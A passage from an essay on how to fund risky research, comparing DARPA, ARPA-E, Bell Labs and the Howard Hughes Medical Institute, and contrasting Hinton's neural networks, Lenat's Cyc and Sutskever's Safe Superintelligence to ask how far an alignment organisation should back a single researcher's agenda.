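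The office also funded a portfolio of separate projects. Time-sharing at MIT could fail without affecting Engelbart's work, and either could fail without much effect on missile defence.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Twenty years later DARPA made a larger bet on computing, spending about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Its annual spending was roughly three times Licklider's, after adjusting for inflation.

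Robert Kahn, who then ran the computing office, designed the initiative. He wanted to advance the whole field together, from chips and parallel computers to the AI programs that would run on them. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for something it could picture. The published plan therefore promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Kahn had a lot of freedom to choose technologies and contractors, but less say over what the technologies would be used for. Managers of the applications had to meet a schedule of demonstrations that depended on advances in vision and reasoning nobody had yet made.

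The advances did not come on schedule. In 1985 the self-driving vehicle could follow a test road at about walking pace. It became faster over the next two years but was still far from usable on a battlefield. Kahn left in 1985. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought much of the AI work was making no progress and cut its funding heavily. The vehicle project ended soon afterwards, but funding for parallel computers continued.

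The initiative helped pay for several early parallel computers and for progress in speech recognition, and DARPA's AI research led to a planning tool that the military used to move supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. But the initiative did not produce the machine intelligence its plan had promised.

Unlike the projects in Licklider's office, the parts of the initiative depended on each other. The vehicle needed better vision software, which needed faster computers, and everything had to be ready by a set date. Such dependence is one source of the increasing returns that can justify concentration, but one late part can also hold up the others.

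The episode also shows how a fixed term can help. Schwartz had not designed the plan and could judge it without defending his own past decisions. But abrupt cuts can come too early. Cheney and Van Atta found that DARPA has funded AI in waves, with about five years of support, then a stop, and later another programme. They note that a stop can seriously disrupt a research community. In 2003 DARPA started a new AI programme to build a computerised personal assistant, and SRI, its main contractor, used the technology to develop Siri, which Apple later bought.

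*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the ARPA model is best suited to research with a definite mission, on a technology still in the slow early stage before rapid improvement, in a field where good ideas are not getting the support they need. Computer networks in 1966 fit this description well, but so did machine intelligence in 1983. A government can use the description to decide where to try the model, but not to predict which programmes will succeed.

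### How much freedom managers actually have

Only part of DARPA works the way it is usually described, with managers bringing their own ideas and being left to pursue them. Cheney and Van Atta studied how nine programmes began and found no standard process. Managers' own ideas mattered most in the offices closest to basic science. Managers took more direction from above in offices that built weapons and other large systems, and throughout the agency under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2009.

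Stealth aircraft are one of DARPA's most famous successes, and the idea came from a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers. In 1974 he suggested to a deputy office director at DARPA that someone design a combat aircraft that radar could hardly detect. DARPA assigned the job to a new program manager, Ken Perko, who asked aircraft companies for ideas. Most offered only slight improvements. DARPA paid for several small studies, and Lockheed, which it had not invited, asked to take part without payment. By summer 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA chose Lockheed to build the prototype, which flew successfully in 1977.

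Heilmeier had refused to go ahead unless the Air Force supported the project. The Air Force doubted that stealth was worth the loss in performance, and agreed only when the Pentagon promised not to take the money from existing Air Force programmes. DARPA eventually committed to a single design, but it compared several cheap ones first, much as Nelson recommended for fighter aircraft.

The personal assistant programme also started with the agency's leadership. Tether hired Ron Brachman, a well-known AI researcher, to lead the computing office and develop the programme. When SRI submitted a plan to combine many branches of AI, Tether rejected it and told the team to focus on machine learning. David Gunning, who managed the programme for five years, joined after the proposals had come in.

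### What ARPA-E's records show

We can't judge from stories about DARPA whether its managers choose better than a committee would. ARPA-E, an energy research agency that Congress modelled on DARPA and first funded in 2009, provides better evidence. Its program directors, the equivalent of DARPA's program managers, serve renewable three-year terms. They recommend which projects to fund or end, but the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that the agency's director makes the decision. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, so we can compare the program directors' choices with the reviewers' scores.

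Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals each programme would have funded if it had chosen those with the highest average scores. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished, 55% would not have been funded under that rule.

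Each extra point in the reviewers' average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. But among proposals with the same average, directors tended to prefer those on which the reviewers disagreed, as people who distrust committees would hope. They favoured proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and a low score from another did not seem to put them off. They were also more likely to choose a proposal that a reviewer called "creative", even after accounting for its score.

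It is harder to say whether the directors chose well. Projects that scored below the cutoff were about as likely as the others to lead to a publication, a patent application, or a commercial step such as private investment. But when Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of the average, projects below the cutoff were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application.

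The results may be similar because the directors saw promise that the reviewers missed, or because the scores are poor predictors of how a project will turn out, in which case a lottery among the reasonable proposals might have done as well. Nobody can tell which, because there are no results for the proposals that ARPA-E rejected. The outcomes also cover only the first few years, whereas the case for discretion depends on rare successes that may take decades to appear.

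The directors also told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted variety. A programme on batteries for electric cars received 74 full proposals and funded nine, including work on new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. So even within a single programme, someone with the power to pick favourites used it partly to spread the risk.

ARPA-E also keeps records of what happens after a project starts. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* describes how directors meet each team every quarter and rate its progress green, yellow or red. A red rating means that a project has missed an important milestone and may not recover. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than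 to good.

ARPA-E rarely terminated projects early. The National Academies counted 25 early endings among the 440 projects in that part of its analysis, or about 6%. The acting director gave a similar figure around 2014, 18 out of 362, in Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. Yet about 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, so most projects in trouble got a chance to recover. ARPA-E limits the cost of a bad project mainly by giving every project an end date, usually within three years. A team that wants more money must then make a new case for it, so a bad project can end without anyone having to make the unpleasant decision to shut it down.

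About 70% of the projects changed director at least once. The National Academies found that these projects were no more likely than the others to end early or finish with a red rating, and were somewhat more likely to lead to a patent application. Projects therefore did not seem to depend on the conviction of the person who had chosen them. However, most were engineering projects with clear targets, and a new director may find it harder to take over a theoretical agenda that only its founder fully understands.

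### Individuals, stopping rules, or both

The best statistical evidence that DARPA's managers know something useful comes from *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025), a preliminary paper on the agency's grants from 2012 to 2019. Organisations where the programme manager had previously worked or studied received more funding, which could be favouritism. But they also produced more patents, and their patents received more citations, even after allowing for past patents and past DARPA funding. The same firms showed no such advantage in programmes run by other managers. The advantage was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders usually know less.

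This suggests that managers have useful private knowledge about who can do good work. It is weaker evidence that they choose problems well, which is what matters for an alignment organisation built around one person's vision. More money may also lead to more patents regardless of who receives it, and patents are a poor measure of military breakthroughs.

Stefanie Tompkins, then the head of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, said that about 30% of new managers turn out to be "amazing", but that nobody can tell beforehand which ones. Her figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is roughly right and a quarter of the managers leave each year, the agency hires about 25 replacements and gets seven or eight excellent ones. A laboratory that backs only its founder's agenda has one chance of getting an excellent manager, and it may have nobody with the authority to end that agenda.

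The evidence can't separate how much of DARPA's success comes from its people and how much from its rules for stopping programmes, because DARPA has always had both. The two also support each other. A director can approve a strange idea from an untested manager because the programme will cost a small share of the budget and end within a few years. Without those limits, the director would have good reason to be more cautious about whom to trust. The record therefore supports freedom for individuals inside an agency that can absorb their failures, but gives little support to that freedom on its own.

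The record is also selective. DARPA lists the internet, stealth aircraft, miniature GPS receivers, drones, flat-screen displays and brain-computer interfaces among its achievements. But if the agency runs 250 programmes and each lasts about four years, it starts around 60 a year, and most of them are unknown to the public. Cheney and Van Atta acknowledge that they did not choose their nine cases at random, and that it is easier to find information on programmes that DARPA wants to publicise. The famous cases are evidence that the arrangement can produce enormous successes, but not of how often it does, or of whether the same money spent another way would have produced more.

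Attempts to copy DARPA have had mixed results. Britain's ARIA and several American agencies have adopted versions of the model. One American version, for homeland security, had $38 million in 2007, when DARPA had $3.1 billion. According to the National Academies, its parent department tightly controlled its spending and mostly chose conventional projects of moderate risk. Elliott told Statecraft that people involved in the agency also blamed its lack of a clear mission. DARPA, by contrast, works for the US military, which can pay to develop the results of successful programmes.

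## Bell Labs and long-term support

ARPA's managers usually had four or five years to get a project under way. Many researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the other precedent that advocates of commitment often cite, stayed for their whole careers. Bell Labs developed technology for AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly until an antitrust case broke it up in 1984. Bell Labs staff invented the transistor, the silicon solar cell and the Unix operating system, and one of its mathematicians, Claude Shannon, founded information theory.

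### Where the money and the problems came from

AT&T earned its income from telephone service, which people kept buying in good years and bad. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* reports that a few pennies of every dollar spent on long-distance calls went to Bell Labs and Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company. IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* explains that this steady funding let research managers look 10 or 20 years ahead.

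Long-term research was only a small part of Bell Labs' work. In *Memories*, Noll (2015) describes the laboratory in the 1960s, when he was an engineer there. In 1965 it had over 14,000 employees, of whom about 850 (roughly 6%) worked in the Research Area. Most of the others developed specific equipment for the telephone network. Research cost about 0.3% of the telephone system's revenue, so AT&T could wait a long time for results without putting itself at risk.

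John Pierce, who directed communications research at Bell Labs, also thought that a company selling a service could support research better than one selling products, because its income fluctuated less. But the money didn't reach the researchers automatically. In *Mervin Joe Kelly*, a memoir of the man who ran the laboratory in the 1950s, Pierce (1975) recalls that Kelly twice submitted his resignation to AT&T's president because important work was short of funds, and got the money both times.

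Bell Labs also found problems to work on in the telephone network. Some engineers spent a few months working at a local telephone company and came back knowing what went wrong there. Chemists found a way to cover cables in polyethylene instead of lead. Bell Labs tested each new system in the field before Western Electric manufactured it and AT&T's own companies installed it. A researcher whose idea needed fifteen years could therefore know from the start who would use it and what it would have to do.

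However, the monopoly left AT&T with no competitor to hurry it, and the company often waited to introduce what its laboratory had invented, as Butler (2010) found in his study of Western Electric's history.

### How Bell Labs chose its work

Kelly became director of research in 1936 and was president from 1951 to 1959. He divided technical work into three kinds. Research, along with the early development of new devices, had no schedule, because he thought nobody could predict when a really new idea would work. The development of specific systems had a strict schedule. He put the systems engineers, about 10% of the technical staff, between the two. They knew both the research and the telephone network, and they decided which new systems were worth developing, what each should do and what it should cost.

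Kelly's favourite example was the Nike anti-aircraft missile. A study found that the necessary knowledge already existed except in one area of radar. Bell Labs researched that area first and started the missile project only after filling the gap. Kelly had seen other military programmes mix research with scheduled development to save time, and he thought they had lost time instead. DARPA's self-driving vehicle later ran into the same problem.

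Kelly believed that new ideas come from individual minds, and he made his own decisions without seeking consensus. Pierce, who was rather afraid of him, says that Kelly's confident technical judgements were sometimes wrong, but that he would admit it. One vice president learned never to oppose Kelly in a meeting, and instead mentioned points he might have missed the next morning. Kelly usually then changed his position at least a little.

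Accounts differ on how free the researchers were. The physicist Douglas Osheroff, quoted in Physics Today's *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's gold standard for innovation*, remembered that people in his area could research whatever they wanted. Noll thinks managers were good at making it seem that way. They hired people whose dissertations matched the laboratory's interests. A researcher with a new idea had to convince only a department head, with no written proposal or outside review. But the department heads met every year to rank their staff, and someone who produced nothing for long enough would get a different assignment. Managers also closed whole lines of work, including research on intelligence in pigeons and a project to send calls through hollow metal pipes, which optical fibre later made unnecessary.

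The laboratory was therefore patient, but it did stop some projects. The people who decided when to stop had done research themselves, and most of them had no personal stake in any one project. Pierce doubted that the arrangement would work without leaders of that quality. Under weaker leaders, he thought, research could easily drift from the organisation's purpose, and the rest of the organisation could easily ignore the research.

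### The transistor

A telephone signal fades as it travels, so a long-distance line needs amplifiers. In the 1930s these were vacuum tubes, in which a weak signal controls a stream of electrons from a heated filament. Tubes used a lot of power, gave off heat and eventually burned out. Kelly's group had raised the life of the tubes in telephone amplifiers from 1,000 hours to 80,000, so he knew their limits well. Telephone exchanges connected calls with mechanical relays, which were slow and also wore out. Soon after William Shockley, a young physicist, joined Bell Labs in 1936, Kelly told him that he hoped electronic switches would replace the relays.

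Semiconductors, such as silicon and germanium, offered a possible way to do both jobs. They conduct electricity less well than metals, and physicists can change how well they conduct. Shockley later credited his first design to Kelly's interest in new devices and to new theories about copper oxide, another semiconductor. He and Walter Brattain, an experimental physicist, tried to build an amplifier from copper oxide around 1940, but it didn't work. Both men then left for military research during the war. Meanwhile, scientists working on radar learned to make much purer silicon and germanium.

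In 1945 Kelly set up a group to study solids, led by Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan. Brattain and the theorist John Bardeen joined it. Shockley now wanted to use the field effect. He would put a metal plate very close to a thin layer of silicon and give the plate an electric charge. The charge should draw electrons into the layer and let more current flow along it, so a weak signal on the plate would control a strong current in the silicon. He calculated that the effect should be easy to measure, but nobody could detect it. In 1946 Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the silicon were shielding the inside from the plate.

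The group then put the amplifier aside and studied semiconductor surfaces for more than a year. The project might well have been rated red under ARPA-E's quarterly system. In November 1947 Brattain discovered, partly by luck, that a liquid in contact with the silicon let the electric field get past the trapped electrons. He and Bardeen spent the next month trying variations. On 16 December they pressed two gold contacts, about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, onto a piece of germanium, and found that a small current through one contact controlled a larger current through the other. This was the first transistor, although it did not work by the field effect.

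It took years to turn this into a useful product. The first transistors were noisy and fragile, and no two behaved quite alike. Kelly immediately formed a development group next to the researchers to learn how to make transistors properly. Shockley designed a sturdier type, the junction transistor, in January 1948, but Bell Labs did not have a good one until 1950. It needed large single crystals of germanium, which a chemist named Gordon Teal had been asking to grow but Shockley thought were unnecessary. Teal did much of the work in the evenings until Jack Morton, who ran the development group, found him some money. The junction transistor might have taken longer if Shockley had controlled all the semiconductor work at Bell Labs.

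The field effect also worked eventually. Around 1960 Martin Atalla and Dawon Kahng, also at Bell Labs, used a layer of silicon oxide to deal with the trapped electrons, and most transistors today are of this type. A laboratory that had judged Shockley's idea by the experiments of 1945 would have rejected it. AT&T opened its first large electronic exchange in 1965, almost thirty years after Kelly had described the idea to Shockley.

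Kelly showed exceptional patience in pursuing one aim for decades while the people working on it changed their methods several times. But he did not bet the laboratory on it. The group that invented the transistor was small, and in the same years Bell Labs was developing microwave links, coaxial cables, undersea cables and automatic dialling, none of which depended on the group's success. The first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, still used vacuum tubes in its amplifiers.

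### The Picturephone

Bell Labs was just as persistent with the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and a camera. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* recounts that by 1969 Bell Labs had spent more than a decade researching such devices. AT&T demonstrated an early version at the New York World's Fair in 1964. It also opened public booths, where a three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, but few people used them.

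AT&T nevertheless launched a new model for homes and offices in Pittsburgh in 1970. Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, and an amplifier for every mile of line. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that the company expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. After a year, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. AT&T eventually withdrew the service, which had cost over $500 million to develop.

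According to Noll, Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president, was a powerful champion of the project, and its only consumer research was the demonstration at the fair. Noll blames an attitude that Bell Labs knew best what customers wanted. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), he calls the Picturephone an impressive technology that failed in the market. *Prospects for video telephony*, a reply to him, argued that he had overstated the failure, because later field trials showed people regularly using video calls. Video calls have since become ordinary, so the idea was sound. But they arrived on computers and mobile phones that people had bought for other reasons, and another twenty years of work on the Picturephone would not have produced those devices.

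Bell Labs was patient with both the transistor and the Picturephone, so patience alone doesn't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. One difference is that physicists could test the transistor cheaply by measuring whether a piece of germanium amplified a signal, and AT&T already knew that it needed better amplifiers. Bell Labs could also test whether a Picturephone transmitted a clear picture, but it couldn't use the telephone network to find out whether people wanted one. The first real test of demand came after AT&T had spent most of the money and ignored the warning sign of the empty booths. Kelly, by contrast, expanded the work on transistors after December 1947, when he had one that worked.

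An alignment agenda could resemble either project. A team may make steady technical progress towards a tool and find out only at the end that it does not make powerful systems safer. Long-term support is much less risky if someone can check early whether the result would be useful.

### Hamming on important problems

The best-known account of how individuals worked at Bell Labs is *You and Your Research* (1986), a talk by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years there. Hamming asked why so few scientists do work that anyone remembers. One of his answers was commitment. He thought most great scientists are so absorbed in their problem that even their subconscious has nothing else to work on. He said that people with more talent who merely dabble get less done.

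Advocates of a single bet could cite much of this, but Hamming's criterion for an important problem is less favourable to their case. He thought a problem was important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel or antigravity, even though success would have brought a Nobel Prize and any amount of money, because nobody had a reasonable way to start. By his standard, an organisation justifying an alignment agenda has to explain what its researchers would do first and why that might work, as well as how large the danger is.

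Hamming also observed that great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind and wait for an idea that bears on one of them. When one comes, they drop everything else. They commit intensely, but only once they see an opening, and they can move to another problem later. He wanted researchers to believe in a theory enough to go ahead and to doubt it enough to notice its faults. He mentioned that Darwin wrote down every piece of evidence against his own views because he would otherwise forget it. Hamming also recommended a substantial change of field about every seven years. After helping to found the theory of error-correcting codes, he stopped reading papers about it to force himself to work on something else.

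Hamming recalls that he thought little of a colleague named Clogston and would have fired him. Pierce kept him on, and Clogston went on to invent a new kind of cable, followed by a steady stream of good ideas. Hamming was an excellent judge of problems by most standards, but he misjudged Clogston, who was lucky that other people's research taste also counted at Bell Labs.

Hamming's evidence consists of biographies, conversations and his own experience. He noticed that people who kept their office doors open were more likely to do important work in the long run than people who shut them, but admitted that he could not prove the open door made a difference. He was also advising individuals. When someone in the audience asked what managers could do, he replied that they could do very little, and that managing research would need a different talk. If every scientist in a laboratory followed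 his advice and committed fully to one problem at a time, the laboratory would still be working on hundreds of problems.

### Evidence from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

A fairer test of patience would compare similar scientists who received different kinds of support. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) makes this comparison in American biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction as they like. Its first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who loses the appointment gets time to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, usually pays for a specific project over three to five years and is much less forgiving when a grant comes up for renewal.

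Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. They used prizewinners because the institute chooses people who are already doing very well, so the average NIH grantee would be a poor comparison. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records, such as publications, citations and funding, most resembled those of the appointees. They then measured how each group's output changed after the appointment date, which removes the effect of any difference between the groups that stayed constant over time.

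They estimated that an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. The subjects of their papers changed more, and journals from a wider range of fields cited them.

Azoulay and his co-authors read the flops as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. The evidence for this is weak, because flops rose only about as much as total output and so remained roughly the same share of an appointee's papers. The rise in top papers is more striking because it far exceeded the rise in output.

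The main doubt is whether the two groups were alike. The institute interviews its candidates and may see promise that does not yet show in their citations. If so, some of these scientists would have done better anyway, and the weighting could not correct for that. An appointment also brings more money, prestige and contact with other excellent scientists, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the longer horizon. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, suggests that an effect this large may be too good to be true. It also questions whether the approach would work beyond a narrow elite, a doubt Azoulay has expressed himself.

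Even so, this is better evidence for patience than anything in the history of Bell Labs, because it includes a comparison group and a count of failures. If it carries over to alignment, it suggests giving good researchers five years or more, freedom to change their minds, and tolerance of early failure at their first review. It doesn't support giving them all the same agenda, because the institute spread its money across 73 people in those few years alone, and each chose their own problems.

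## Neural networks, Cyc and individual research judgement

The scientists in the Hughes study were already doing very well by the standards of their field, but the case for commitment is more about researchers whose peers think they are wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a common example, worked on neural networks for about 40 years before most AI researchers took them seriously. Douglas Lenat was just as stubborn about a rival idea, Cyc, but it never gave machines the common sense he had promised.

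### Hinton and neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and it learns from examples by adjusting those strengths. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks, with one layer of adjustable connections, could not learn some basic distinctions. Most AI researchers preferred to write programs that reasoned with explicit rules. When Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, his supervisor had recently lost faith in neural networks and kept urging him to work on something else.

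In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, which trains multi-layer networks by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun used it to train networks to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s banks were using them to process cheques. But large networks were slow and hard to train. Newer methods such as support vector machines often did as well and had a clearer mathematical basis, so by about 2000 many researchers had given up on neural networks again.

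The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it began funding a small programme that he directed. Its members included LeCun, by then at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. CIFAR's money mostly let them meet and exchange ideas, while they kept their own laboratories and methods. In 2007, when the organisers of a leading machine learning conference turned down a workshop on deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), the group held an unofficial one alongside the conference with CIFAR's support.

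The breakthrough came in 2012, in an annual contest based on a collection of photographs called ImageNet. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. The programs then made five guesses about each new picture, and scored an error if none was right. The network that Hinton entered with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had an error rate of 15.3%. The next best entry had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Within a few years nearly everyone working on computer vision had switched to neural networks.

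Hinton was right about the general idea, but not about every detail. In 2006 he had revived interest in deep networks with a method for training them one layer at a time, without labels, but the 2012 network did not use it. He also needed other people's work, including the ImageNet collection and graphics cards designed for video games, though the 2012 network needed only two of these cards. Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers so small that their demonstrations convinced nobody.

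### Lenat and Cyc

In the 1970s Lenat wrote a program that proposed new mathematical concepts, and won a leading prize for young AI researchers. The program and its successor both started promisingly but then stopped making discoveries. Lenat decided that they lacked common sense, the enormous stock of everyday knowledge that people rarely write down, such as the fact that parents are older than their children. He proposed to write it down in formal logic, so that a computer could draw conclusions from it.

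At a meeting in 1983, Lenat and several other leading AI researchers, including Minsky, estimated that this would take between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years. Lenat started work in 1984 at a research consortium that American technology companies had set up in Texas to compete with Japan. His staff were to enter knowledge by hand for about ten years. By the mid-1990s, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn most of the rest that way, with some human help.

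Cyc never learned to read well enough to replace its staff. Lenat moved the project into his own company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and his staff went on adding knowledge for decades. By 2017 Cyc held about 1.5 million terms and 25 million facts and rules. Outsiders have estimated that the project took around 2,000 person-years and cost about $200 million. The 1983 meeting's estimate of the work was therefore quite accurate, but Lenat was badly wrong about what it would achieve.

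Cycorp found customers, including a hospital that used Cyc to search for patients who met a study's criteria. But when Lenat died in 2023, language models trained on ordinary text could already answer most of the everyday questions he had built Cyc to handle. In his last paper, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that such models would need explicit reasoning like Cyc's to be trustworthy.

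### What an outsider could have seen in 1995 and 2005

Two bets made at Bell Labs in 1995 show how uncertain the future of neural networks looked. Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, bet Larry Jackel a dinner that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks like those of 1995. Jackel won, since people were still using them. But he lost the other bet, that by 2000 someone would have explained mathematically why large networks worked as well as they did.

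An outsider in 1995 could have compared neural networks with other methods on the same handwritten digits, but Cyc was much harder to check. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited the project in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions, but could try only a few and concluded that most of the others were beyond it. Cyc was also not close to reading on its own, although the date by which it was supposed to do so was approaching.

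By 2005 the contrast was clearer. A neural network had the best published result on the standard set of digits, with an error rate of 0.4%. Cycorp had entered a contest to build a system that could answer questions from an advanced high-school chemistry exam, and its system finished last of three. Cyc was also about ten years past its deadline for reading.

The outsider could also have asked what each approach needed in order to improve. Neural networks needed data and computing power, which were getting cheaper every year, while Cyc needed skilled people to write logic, and their time was not getting cheaper.

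So an outsider had good reasons to prefer neural networks to Cyc, certainly by 2005 and arguably by 1995. That evidence would not have justified betting everything on neural networks, because support vector machines also did well on public tests, and good results on digits did not show that a network could recognise a dog in a photograph. In 1984 hardly any of this evidence existed, and someone choosing between the two men could easily have chosen Lenat, who had the prize, the corporate sponsors and the agreement of eminent colleagues that the job was feasible.

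### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted or succeeded. Suppose 100 researchers each hold an unfashionable idea, and five of the ideas are right. All five researchers with the right ideas persist despite criticism, and so do 80 of the 95 who are wrong. Someone who interviews only the five successful researchers will find that they all ignored their critics, and may conclude that ignoring critics leads to success. But only five of the 85 who persisted were right, which is about 6%, compared with 5% of the whole group.

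Hinton is one of the five and Lenat one of the 80. Both had a distinguished early career and a reasonable explanation of why the rest of the field was mistaken, and both kept going for about four decades, so persistence can't explain why only one of them succeeded. Even this comparison probably overstates how often persistence succeeds, because Cyc is a famous failure and most people who spend a career on a wrong idea are unknown outside their own department.

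The same problem affects the advice that successful researchers give. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah quotes the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy as saying that most of his mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas everybody had initially dismissed. Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias. He suspects that many doctoral students would struggle if they set their own agenda from the start.

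### Whether taste can be learned

Perhaps Hinton had better taste than Lenat. Olah defines research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the term more broadly to mean the intuitions and judgement behind any research decision without an obvious right answer, such as which odd result to follow up or which experiment would separate two explanations. He thinks taste draws on gut feeling, technical knowledge, a sense of what matters in the field, and enough conviction to get through setbacks.

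Olah and Nanda both think that people can learn taste, although Nanda allows that talent matters too. The slow feedback that Olah described makes this difficult, and feedback is slowest on the largest choices. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but if a large research direction takes five years to judge, a 40-year career provides only eight lessons. Someone can therefore be excellent at experiments but have had very little practice at choosing an agenda. Nanda also thinks that taste often transfers poorly between fields, and that researchers usually become confident well before their intuitions justify it.

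Both recommend getting feedback from a mentor. A student can have the mentor rate a list of ideas, or predict the mentor's answer to a question before hearing it. If this works, an experienced researcher can pass on some of their taste. But students who learn this way can also pick up their mentor's mistakes. Olah suggests that researchers ask how their own community's taste has been wrong in the last few years. This may be hard in an organisation that hired everyone to pursue its founder's vision.

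### Sutskever's "top-down belief"

Ilya Sutskever has perhaps the best record of anyone who defends conviction. After the ImageNet result he co-founded OpenAI, where he was an early advocate of making language models much larger. When Patel asked him in November 2025 what research taste is, Sutskever said he is guided by a sense of how AI ought to be, which comes from thinking correctly about people. For example, he thinks the brain's neurons probably matter, because there are so many of them, but its folds probably don't. He looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain, and trusts an idea more when it has more of these.

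He called this trust a "top-down belief", and said it sustains a researcher when experiments contradict the idea. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and the researcher often can't tell which. Someone who always trusted the data would sometimes abandon a correct idea because of a bug. At Bell Labs, for example, Shockley's calculation for the field-effect transistor was right, but trapped electrons were spoiling the experiment.

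A researcher who strongly believes in an idea can reasonably continue after several failures, but enough failures should still end the project. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of an idea. If it is right, each experiment still has a 50% chance of failing because of a bug, and if it is wrong, every experiment fails. One failure should lower the researcher's confidence to 67%, and five in a row should lower it to 11%. Someone who began 99% sure would still be 76% sure after five failures, but only 9% sure after ten.

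How much a failure counts against an idea depends on how often the researcher would expect a correct idea to fail. Lenat could attribute almost any wrong answer from Cyc to knowledge his staff had not yet entered. If a researcher expects even a correct idea to keep failing until the work is nearly finished, earlier failures are barely evidence against it, and the researcher can go on believing in it for a whole career. An alignment agenda that promises results only when it is complete has the same weakness. Its advocates would need to name an earlier result that they expect if they are right but would not expect if they are wrong.

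### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after leading an alignment team there, and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI set out to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without selling less capable products first. Its single technical direction is based on Sutskever's belief that current models generalise much worse than people do and that a better principle of learning exists. He told Patel he has opinions about what that principle is but could not discuss them in detail.

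SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. Sutskever argued that this went further than it seemed, because larger companies spend most of their computing power on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel said that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that nobody needs the largest computers to show that a new idea works. He said the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 processors in any experiment.

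Sutskever was less committed to going straight to superintelligence than SSI's reputation suggests. Asked whether that was still the plan, he said "maybe". He had come to think it more important for people to see powerful AI gradually, because they find it so hard to imagine. He might also change course if progress took too long. He expected an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He described SSI as an attempt to find out whether some promising ideas were correct.

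Gross, who had been chief executive, left for Meta in 2025 after Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to provide the company with its newest computing platform. Nvidia also invested $5 billion, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion and suggested that the company might soon show its first product.

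Xataka thinks that Nvidia would not have invested so much without being reasonably sure that the work was making progress. That is possible, but Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't depend on SSI succeeding. SSI has kept its research almost entirely secret, so outsiders can't run the checks that separated neural networks from Cyc. They have to rely on Sutskever's record, which is mostly in making AI more capable. If Nanda is right that taste transfers poorly, that record is weaker evidence of his judgement on how to make AI safe.

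### Do safety researchers share the same taste?

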